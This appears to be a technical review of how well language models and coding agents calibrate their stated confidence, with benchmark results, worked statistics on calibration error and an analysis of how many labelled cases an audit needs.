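| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
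| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The random guesser scores well because its answers are right with a probability of only 0.25, and an event with that probability has less variance than one with a probability of 0.6. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always says so scores 0.24, which is worse than the guesser, although its answers are far more useful. The last column is therefore a fairer test of the confidences. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pass it despite scoring worse than the guesser, and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly ties. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fails badly. Its confidences were nearly all either close to 25 or above 80, and had little relation to whether the answer was right.

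ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because of its Brier score. But GPT-5 Standard had practically the same ECE and accuracy, so Claude's advantage must come mostly from discrimination. The differences at the top are also small. Repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview varied by 0.012, and that variation doesn't include the luck of which 200 questions were on the test.

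Larger models mostly had lower Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. Newer models weren't always better. Flash-Lite was among the most recent but did worse than some older models. Some results reflect company policy. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7 per cent of questions, mostly because it declined to reproduce text from copyrighted books. Such refusals count as random answers with 25 per cent confidence.

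On the unknowable questions, strong models usually gave their confidence as 25 per cent but were right much more often. Some of the wrong options may have been less plausible, for instance an unlikely colour for a kiosk. If so, a careful guesser could beat 25 per cent without knowing the fact, and the models were underconfident because they overestimated the questions' difficulty.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

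*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) compared 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan registered in advance. Average stated confidence was 88 per cent and average accuracy was 79 per cent. That nine-point gap is an average that includes both overconfidence and underconfidence, as two of the sets show: 86 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT), and 173 reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test.

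| | Puzzles: accuracy | Puzzles: confidence | Reading: accuracy | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.4% | 89.5% | 91.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 71.4% | 98.8% | 82.6% |
| o3 | 96.5% | 81.5% | 97.7% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 92.7% |

GPT-4o solved just over a third of the logic puzzles and o3 solved nearly all of them, yet GPT-4o was more confident. An operator choosing between them by average confidence would have picked the wrong model. All five models were underconfident on the reading questions, where they made few mistakes.

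In another dataset, HaluEval, the models rated ready-made answers that the prompt falsely presented as their own. Of these answers, 52 per cent were true. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96 per cent, with an ECE of 0.45, while o3's was 54 per cent, with an ECE of 0.02. Models tend to trust answers presented as their own, so the wording of the prompt may account for part of Claude's error.

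Psychologists described the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*. People become more overconfident as questions get harder, and they are underconfident on easy ones. Comparing different tests can't show that difficulty causes this pattern, because tests such as logic puzzles and reading questions also differ in many other ways. Michael and colleagues therefore built a test in which only the difficulty changes.

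### Life tables as an answer key

*LifeEval* gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess the age at which the person will die. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. No single death can show whether that probability was right, but the life tables of the US Social Security Administration contain the chance of dying at each age. For a person of sex $s$ and age $a$, a guess $k$ with a margin of $r$ years is right with probability

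$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age.

Take a man of 90 and a guess of 91 with a margin of one year. If the chances of dying at 90, 91 and 92 are 0.15, 0.16 and 0.18, the guess is right with probability

$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.16 + 0.85 \times 0.84 \times 0.18 = 0.415.$$

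A model that states 0.60 is overconfident by 0.185 on this one question.

The tables also show how hard each question is. The best possible guess is right in 56.8 per cent of cases on average, and most of the models came close to that limit, with accuracies between 53 and 54.5 per cent. Differences in accuracy, which confound many comparisons of ECE, therefore explain very little here.

| Average | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
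|---|---|---|
| Score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |

The last row gives the slope of a line fitted to overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the best achievable probability. If a model's guesses are close to the best possible, a slope of 0 means its confidence falls as fast as its chance of being right, and a slope of 1 means its confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80 per cent and was generally no lower for a margin of one year than for a margin of twenty.

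Across all the models, answers with a one-year margin had an average confidence of 34.2 per cent and a true probability of 9.6 per cent. With a 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 per cent. The hard-easy effect therefore appears even when only the margin differs.

The advantage of reasoning models is less certain, because some of them may have memorized the tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71 per cent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in almost none from the two Claude reasoning models. On answers without any such evidence, those two had ECEs of 0.037 and 0.071, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o, the best chat model on the full test. The gap between reasoning and chat models is therefore real for some pairs but slight for others.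 The two groups also differ in size and age, and all the models were prompted to reason briefly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### How noise produces the hard-easy effect

No special bias is needed to explain this pattern. Take a predictor that gets equal numbers of easy questions, which it answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and hard ones, which it answers correctly 30 per cent of the time. In 70 per cent of cases it reports the true probability, and in the other 30 per cent it reports 0.9 or 0.3 at random. Its average confidence is then

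$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.81 \quad \text{on easy questions,}$$
$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.39 \quad \text{on hard ones.}$$

The predictor's overall confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, but it is underconfident by nine points on the easy questions and overconfident by nine points on the hard ones. This is because the random reports pull its average confidence on each group towards the middle. They also make its calibration worse. Only 81 per cent of the answers reported at 0.9 are right, and 39 per cent of those reported at 0.3 are, so the ECE is 0.09.

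Michael and colleagues favour this explanation, which psychologists first proposed for people. The averages fit it, but they would also fit a model that gives the same confidence score to nearly every question by default, as Claude Haiku 3 seems to have done. In both cases, confidence changes too little with difficulty.

In the example, the errors cancel over the whole set because the random reports average 0.6, the same as the accuracy. If the same predictor gets only hard questions and reports confidence in the same way, it is overconfident by nine points overall. The average overconfidence on a benchmark therefore depends partly on how hard the benchmark is. Few other benchmarks were designed to be as hard for models as Humanity's Last Exam.

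### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of subjects. According to the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard from Scale Labs, one of the exam's two makers, a question with an exact answer could enter only if several leading models got it wrong. This rule makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is right on 90% of the questions it answers with 0.9 confidence, and the exam includes only the 10% it gets wrong, its accuracy on the exam is zero while its confidence is still 0.9. The effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions and should be weaker for later ones.

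Each model states a confidence with its answer, and the leaderboard reports a *root-mean-square calibration error*. It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

This measure gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does, so it is never lower than the ECE when both use the same bins. For the thousand answers in the first section, it is 0.069, while the ECE is 0.065.

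The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the leaderboard's figures for eight models as of 1 May 2026. The last column adds accuracy and error. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the error, so this sum is the highest average confidence that fits the two figures.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
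| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

The error falls from 80 to about 50 as accuracy rises, but the last column stays between 82 and 97. Roughly this pattern would appear if the models had become much better at answering while their confidence stayed at 80 or 90 per cent. If so, most of the apparent progress in calibration comes from higher accuracy.

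Models with similar accuracy can have very different calibration errors. On the current leaderboard, the most accurate model gets 54.8 per cent right with an error of 39. The second gets 46.5 per cent right with an error of 20, so its average confidence is at most 67 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has nearly the same accuracy as the second model but an error of 51. In August 2025, the same leaderboard, then published as Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, included a model with an error of 34 and an accuracy of 20.3 per cent. Only one model on the current list has an error below 34, although the best accuracy has more than doubled since then.

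Calibration errors are also missing for some newer results. The leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1 per cent for Sonnet 5.5, one of its latest additions, but does not list its calibration error. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, the overview page for all the company's tests, shows only accuracy in its ranking for the newer Diamond version of the exam.

### Will the whole task succeed?

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, running commands and editing code. Few of its steps are simply right or wrong, and the user mainly cares about the result. An agent's confidence is therefore the probability that the whole task succeeds, given what it has seen so far:

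$$c_t = P(\text{task succeeds} \mid \text{everything up to step } t).$$

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well agents predict success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems that typically need changes to about four files. Automatic tests decide whether a solution works. For each of three models, one agent did the work, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success before it started, at three points along the way, and after it finished. Of the two kinds of reviewer that judged the finished code, one was told to check whether it was correct and the other to look for bugs first.

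| Average predicted success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished code, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished code, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

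All the estimates are too high except Claude's at three quarters of the way, which is too low. Always predicting the actual success rate would give Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The ordinary reviews scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, so an operator would have done much better to ignore them and use the average success rate.

Confidence fell during the work by nearly as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop was not a sign that agents were noticing their own mistakes. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on the failures. At the halfway point, its ECE was 0.19, about half that of its final review, but its AUROC was 0.52. Its estimates had moved closer to the success rate without separating successful runs from failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

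Seeing the finished code didn't clearly help the models predict success either. For all three, the AUROC was slightly higher before the work than in the ordinary review: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, the model gave an estimate of 45 per cent before the work and identified the main risk, an exact setting that the agent would have no way to look up. After reading the code, the reviewer gave an estimate of 82 per cent, but the code failed.

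Checking a model's prediction against a second model's is not much of a safeguard. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

### Why looking for bugs helped calibration but not ranking

Telling GPT to look for bugs lowered its ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 but barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.58 to 0.55. Its estimates fell by an average of 11 points for code that worked and 12 points for code that didn't. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves their order, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Lowering the estimates reduced the ECE because they were all far above GPT's success rate of 35 per cent. If GPT had succeeded on 90 per cent of the tasks, the same instruction would have made its calibration worse.

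An operator could get that improvement by recalibrating the original estimates, without a second review. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT and got an ECE of 0.01. The search for bugs also cost more, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23.

Looking for bugs may have helped the other two models tell failures from successes. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64, though these gains could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change that later failed an 85 per cent chance of success because it looked like the neighbouring code. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the new field further, found that a later function left it out, and gave the change a 25 per cent chance.

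Bias towards their own work can't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own code a 74 per cent chance of success and Gemini's 51 per cent, but Gemini also rated GPT's code higher, giving it 91 per cent and its own 72 per cent. GPT's code did succeed more often, so part of the difference was justified.

### Predicting failure from the run itself

Agents are overconfident outside programming too. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on simulated shopping, household and website tasks, using three ways of asking for its confidence at each step. The ECE of the final confidence ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and the curve lay below the diagonal on every reliability diagram.

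Matsnev also found that a common way of measuring how well such confidences predict failure can be misleading. The method multiplies the confidences of all the steps in a run. On the household tasks, this gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, but replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using only the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. A product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step, and the failed runs were longer, so the result mostly reflected the number of steps. An operator doesn't know that number until the run is over.

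The token probabilities at each step of an agent's run contain more information about whether it will succeed. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) summarizes them in 48 numbers, such as how the probabilities change from step to step and how much they vary within a step. A logistic regression trained on labelled runs then uses these numbers to predict success.

| | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, trained predictor | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, trained predictor |
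|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration improved enormously and ranking barely at all. The predictor seems mostly to have learned that success is rare.

The activations inside the network may give a better ranking. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested two methods that use them, on three small open coding models doing shell, database and Python tasks of up to ten turns. One method averages the activations at the end of each action and trains a probe on the result. The other measures how much the activations change from one stage of the run to the next. In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of these two had the best AUROC and the best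 Brier score, ahead of Zhang and colleagues' method. The best AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.84.

The two methods had the lowest ECE in only three of the nine. On the shell tasks, a predictor based on average token probability had the lowest ECE for DeepSeek-Coder, 0.006. Its AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than chance, and its Brier score of 0.175 was almost exactly what always predicting the 22.5 per cent success rate would give.

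A predictor may achieve a good AUROC by recognizing hard tasks or by recognizing when an attempt is going wrong. An operator can use the first ability to choose which tasks to give an agent, but needs the second to decide whether to stop a run and start again. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates the two abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task.

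One agent, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, played a text-based household game and stated its confidence at every step. Training rewarded it according to the Brier score of that confidence against the final outcome. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the form of the reward, and its success rate did not drop. Much of this improvement came from learning how rarely it succeeded, as its average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Its confidence over the first three steps also became better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent had learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but it did not detectably improve at telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart. In a second text game, it improved slightly at this, by 0.07 over the first three steps.

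The studies by Zhang et al. and Mammen et al. don't separate the effect of task difficulty from signs that a run is failing, so their predictors may also be detecting hard tasks more than failing runs.

### Which results rest on older models

Nearly all these measurements describe models that their developers have since replaced. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models in *ConfidenceBench* are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Scale Labs now lists Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon among the leaders. The work on token probabilities used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and open models. The work on activations and on training an agent's confidence used small open models that were never close to the best.

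The programming results are the most dated. Kaddour and colleagues chose SWE-bench Pro because leading models solved only 23 to 44 per cent of it. On a revised version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, Scale Labs reports 99.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 99.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 99.1 per cent for Fable 5.1. An agent that succeeded this often but still predicted 77 per cent would be underconfident by about 22 points, so the gaps of 34 to 55 points can't be assumed to hold for today's coding agents.

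The hard-easy effect is more likely to last, because it requires only that a model's confidence change too little with difficulty. If it lasts, overconfidence will have moved to tasks that are hard for the new models. The Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, is still hard for agents, and the best one on Scale Labs' list succeeds at 21 per cent of projects. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at about the same rate on the programming tasks, where its reviewers predicted 77 per cent.

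## How many labelled cases does an audit need?

Unlike a benchmark, a deployed system has no answer key, so someone has to judge each answer before it can count towards an audit. The number of judgments limits what the audit can find. A small sample makes the ECE less precise and also biases it upwards, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor appears miscalibrated.

### The error that chance produces

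Suppose a predictor gives ten answers at a confidence of 0.80, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The chance that exactly eight are right is only 30 per cent, and the average gap between measured accuracy and confidence is 0.097.

With $N$ labels spread equally over $M$ bins, and an accuracy of about $a$ in each, the measured accuracy of a bin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)M/N}$. The average size of a normally distributed error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. A perfectly calibrated predictor therefore has an expected measured error of

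$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)\,M}{N}}.$$

For an accuracy near 0.8, this gives:

| Labels | 1 bin | 5 bins | 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

Halving the figure takes four times as many labels. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) checked the effect by simulation, drawing a million samples of 200 cases from a perfectly calibrated predictor whose confidences resembled those of a real image classifier. With the usual 15 bins, the measured error was systematically well above zero.

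Chance adds much less to the measured error of a badly calibrated predictor. If the ten answers had a confidence of 0.95 and the same 80 per cent chance of being right, the true gap would be 0.15 and the average measured gap 0.161. The measured accuracy would usually be below 0.95, so lucky and unlucky samples would mostly cancel out. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) finds the same pattern in simulated models. Small test sets therefore make well and badly calibrated models look more alike than they are.

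On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 Standard, Claude Opus 4.6 and the human volunteer all had ECEs between 0.05 and 0.07. A perfectly calibrated predictor with 76 per cent accuracy would be expected to have an ECE between 0.05 and 0.08 on the benchmark's 200 questions, with five to ten equally filled bins. These ECEs are therefore no evidence of miscalibration, and they can't show which of the three is best calibrated.

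### Too many bins or too few

Using fewer bins reduces the chance error but can hide real errors, because gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) states the general result that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true one. With limited data, chance error tends to raise the measured ECE while cancellation lowers it, so the result can be too high or too low.

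Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, but also depends on the distribution of confidences and on the true calibration curve, which the auditor doesn't know. Their method adds bins until accuracy falls from one bin to the next. They reason that a sensible model shouldn't be less accurate when it is more confident, so a fall is probably due to chance. They used the method to choose among three ways of recalibrating each of ten image classifiers. It picked the best one for seven of the classifiers, while the ordinary ECE did so for three.

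They also found that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased results than bins of equal width. Equal-sized groups are hard to form for stated confidence, which clusters on a few values, but an auditor can treat each value as its own group so that no group mixes different confidences. Measures without bins, such as the smooth calibration error, avoid the choice of bins but are still affected by chance differences.

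### Subtracting the chance error

An auditor can estimate the part of the error that comes from chance and subtract it. This is easiest with squared gaps. Write $u_i = y_i - c_i$ for the difference between label and confidence in case $i$. The ordinary squared gap of a bin is the square of the average $u_i$, which contains the product of every pair of cases and also each case multiplied by itself. For a calibrated predictor, the product of two independent cases averages zero, but a squared number is never negative. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, keep only the products of different cases:

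$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|B_m|-1}\sum_{i \ne j \,\in\, B_m} u_i u_j.$$

For a bin of ten answers at 0.80 confidence with eight correct, this estimate of the squared error is −0.018. A negative squared error is meaningless for a single bin, but it offsets the positive estimates from bins where chance produced a gap between confidence and accuracy, so the average for a calibrated predictor is zero.

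*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) examines how many different confidence values an image classifier can output while keeping its calibration error below 1.5 per cent. The limit was 15 values under the ordinary estimate of that error and 100 under the corrected one. Using 15 values instead of 100 raised the mean squared error of the predictions by 13 per cent, because the coarser values carried less information.

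Another approach uses some of the labels to learn whether confidence is too high or too low at each level, and the rest to measure by how much. If $s(c)$ is +1 where accuracy seems to be above confidence and −1 where it seems to be below, the estimate is the average of $s(c_i)(y_i - c_i)$ over the second set of labels. For the thousand answers of the first section, using the correct direction at every level gives 0.030 + 0.030 + 0.005 = 0.065, the true ECE. Getting the direction wrong for the answers at 0.55 would make the last term negative and give 0.055. A mistake about the direction can only lower the expected result, so this estimate tends to be too low.

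In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) built an estimator on this principle and tested it on the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers. They simulated the labels so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that used the same labels for both steps overestimated the error in 69 to 98 per cent of trials. Versions of the new estimator overestimated it in 13 to 34 per cent, and the recommended version's estimate was typically 84 per cent of the true error. Overall, the recommended version was no more accurate than the ordinary ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin. Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator can be unbiased, even in the simplest setting.

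The direction of the error in a calibration estimate may matter more to an auditor than its size. Someone who wants to show that a model is miscalibrated should use an estimate of miscalibration that tends to be too low, so that nobody can blame the result on chance. An operator who wants to show that the model is well calibrated should prefer one that tends to be too high.

### Intervals and tests

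The most common way to put an interval around an ECE is the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the labelled cases, with repeats allowed, and computes the ECE of each. This treats the chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in the original sample as real and adds new ones. For a calibrated predictor with 100 labels and ten bins, the true ECE is zero, but the original sample's ECE averages about 0.10 and the resampled ones average about 0.14.

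In simulations with 100 cases, Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less often than they should when that error was small. Their own interval starts from the corrected estimate $T$ and accounts for $T$ varying less when the model is calibrated. For a program that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval for the root-mean-square error (not the ordinary ECE) ran from 3.0 to 11.3 per cent, which suggests miscalibration. Their interval ran from 0 to 8.3 per cent, so the program might be perfectly calibrated.

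Sun and colleagues also tested the stated confidence of four language models on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU. With 20 bins, the ordinary ECEs were 37 per cent for Llama-2-7b-chat, 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 7 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated. The method assumes that the test cases were not in the training data. When they mixed training images into the test set of an image classifier, the estimated error fell, and it was close to zero with training images alone.

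A finding of "not significantly miscalibrated" is weak evidence of calibration when an audit has few labelled cases. For a group of answers at one confidence, the natural test compares the number of correct answers with a binomial distribution, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) does for prediction intervals. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence of 0.80 but a true accuracy of 0.70. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level misses this gap more than a third of the time. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) warns that passing such an audit does not show that a model is safe for high-stakes use.

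With many labels, the test can detect gaps too small to matter. At a confidence of 0.80, a measured accuracy of 76 per cent is not significantly different in 50 cases but is in 500. In 10,000 cases, 79 per cent is significantly different too, though few operators would care about a one-point gap. No real model is exactly calibrated, so the test will reject any model if the sample is large enough.

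The number of cases needed also depends on the test. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers two. The first has a guaranteed false-alarm rate at any sample size but often misses real calibration errors. The second detects more of them, but its guarantee holds only as the sample grows large.

An interval for the accuracy at each confidence the model states is usually more informative than a pass-or-fail verdict, because the operator can compare it with the largest acceptable gap between confidence and accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.80, a 95 per cent interval of ±5 percentage points requires 246 labelled cases, and an interval of ±2 points requires 1,537.

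### Telling 97 per cent from 99

Operators often want to use only the answers with the highest confidence, and there a small gap can mean many more errors. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.99 to a group of answers but is right on only 97 per cent of them. It makes three times as many errors as the operator expects. If $p_0$ is the claimed accuracy and $p_1$ the actual one, the number of labels that a one-sided test needs is approximately

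$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2.$$

The first constant limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the second sets the chance of detecting the gap (the *power* of the test) at 80 per cent.

| Claimed accuracy | Actual accuracy | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | about 2,500 |
| 99% | 97% | about 240 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | about 2,400 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of labels needed when errors are rare. An exact test for the middle row needs about 260 labels and rejects the claim if there are six or more errors. If the claim is true, that happens less than 5 per cent of the time.

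Detecting a gap of two percentage points between confidence and accuracy takes a tenth as many labelled cases at 99 per cent confidence as at 80, because the share of right answers varies less from sample to sample when nearly all of them are right. However, an auditor needs ten times as many cases to detect a tripling of the error rate at 99.9 per cent confidence as at 99, because errors are ten times rarer.

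All the labels must come from the group being audited. The system logs its confidence before anyone judges the answer, so an auditor can pick cases with a confidence of 0.99 and label only those.

### Subgroups

Running the same test separately in ten languages takes about 2,400 labels if the log records the language and the auditor can pick 240 cases from each. If the log doesn't record the language, and one language accounts for 5 per cent of the cases, the auditor has to label about 4,800 cases to get 240 in that language.

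Even if the model is calibrated in every language, ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing each language at the 0.5 per cent level keeps that chance at or below 5 per cent, but raises the requirement to about 400 labels per language, or 4,000 in total.

Multicalibration, which covers a large collection of overlapping groups at once, can need fewer labels than testing each group separately. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), estimating the error to a precision of $\delta$ takes at most about $(d+m)/\delta^2$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the number of confidence values and $d$ measures how rich the collection of groups is. But each group's error is weighted by the group's size, so a group with 1 per cent of the users can add at most 0.01 to the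 total, however badly calibrated the model is for it.

### The rate in "The Verification Tax"

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) makes the broadest argument about sample size, which is that better models are harder to audit. Its main result concerns how precisely an auditor can measure the ECE with correctness labels, but it also proves that no method can measure calibration without any.

The result depends on the number of labels $m$, the model's error rate $\varepsilon$, and a smoothness constant $L$, which limits how fast the gap between accuracy and confidence can change with confidence. With $L = 1$, for example, the gaps at confidences of 0.80 and 0.90 can differ by at most 0.10.

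Suppose an auditor uses $B$ bins of equal width. Within a bin, the gap varies by at most $L/B$, so cancelling can hide an error of at most about that size. Each bin holds about $m/B$ labels. If most confidences are close to $1-\varepsilon$, each label has a variance of about $\varepsilon$, and the chance error in a bin is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. The total error is therefore at most about

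$$\frac{L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon B}{m}}.$$

More bins reduce the first term and increase the second. The two are equal when $B = (L^2 m/\varepsilon)^{1/3}$, and each is then

$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many labels instead of the usual four. Wang also proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. The worst case is a model that switches many times between slight overconfidence and slight underconfidence, so that no short range of confidence contains enough labels to show the direction of the error.

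Wang calls the value of this expression the *verification floor* and recommends treating smaller differences between models as ties. With $L = 1$, the floor is 0.022 for all 14,042 questions of MMLU, 0.084 for a single MMLU subject with 250 questions, and 0.136 for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

### Are the floors real limits?

The formula leaves out an unknown constant factor, which the floors set to 1. In the derivation for MMLU, the best number of bins is about 45. Cancelling and chance then each contribute up to 0.022, for a total of up to 0.044. The floors are therefore only order-of-magnitude estimates, and a difference of 0.03 on MMLU may not be verifiable even though it exceeds the floor of 0.022.

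Real models may also be far from the worst case. For Llama-3.1-405B on MMLU, Wang reports an ECE of 0.118 with a bootstrap interval from 0.113 to 0.124. The interval extends about 0.005 either side of the estimate, while the floor for the same model is 0.025. Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when the error is near zero, which is not the case here.

The measurement was so precise because the model was too confident at nearly every level. Its average confidence was 0.96 and its accuracy was 0.84, and the difference of 0.12 is practically the same as the ECE. The same is true of the other two models in the experiment. Such models have no gaps of opposite sign to cancel, so measuring their ECE is about as easy as measuring their accuracy. The floor matters more for a model with small errors in both directions, as may be the case after recalibration.

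Some of the paper's most striking figures come from comparing unlike quantities. Wang concludes that 77 per cent of comparisons between models on single MMLU subjects are noise by measuring differences in accuracy against a floor for calibration. On the 1,534 professional law questions, one model scored 72 per cent and two scored 68. The paper counts this four-point difference (0.04) as a tie because it is below the calibration floor of 0.175, but it exceeds the floor of about 0.023 given by the paper's own formula for comparing accuracies.

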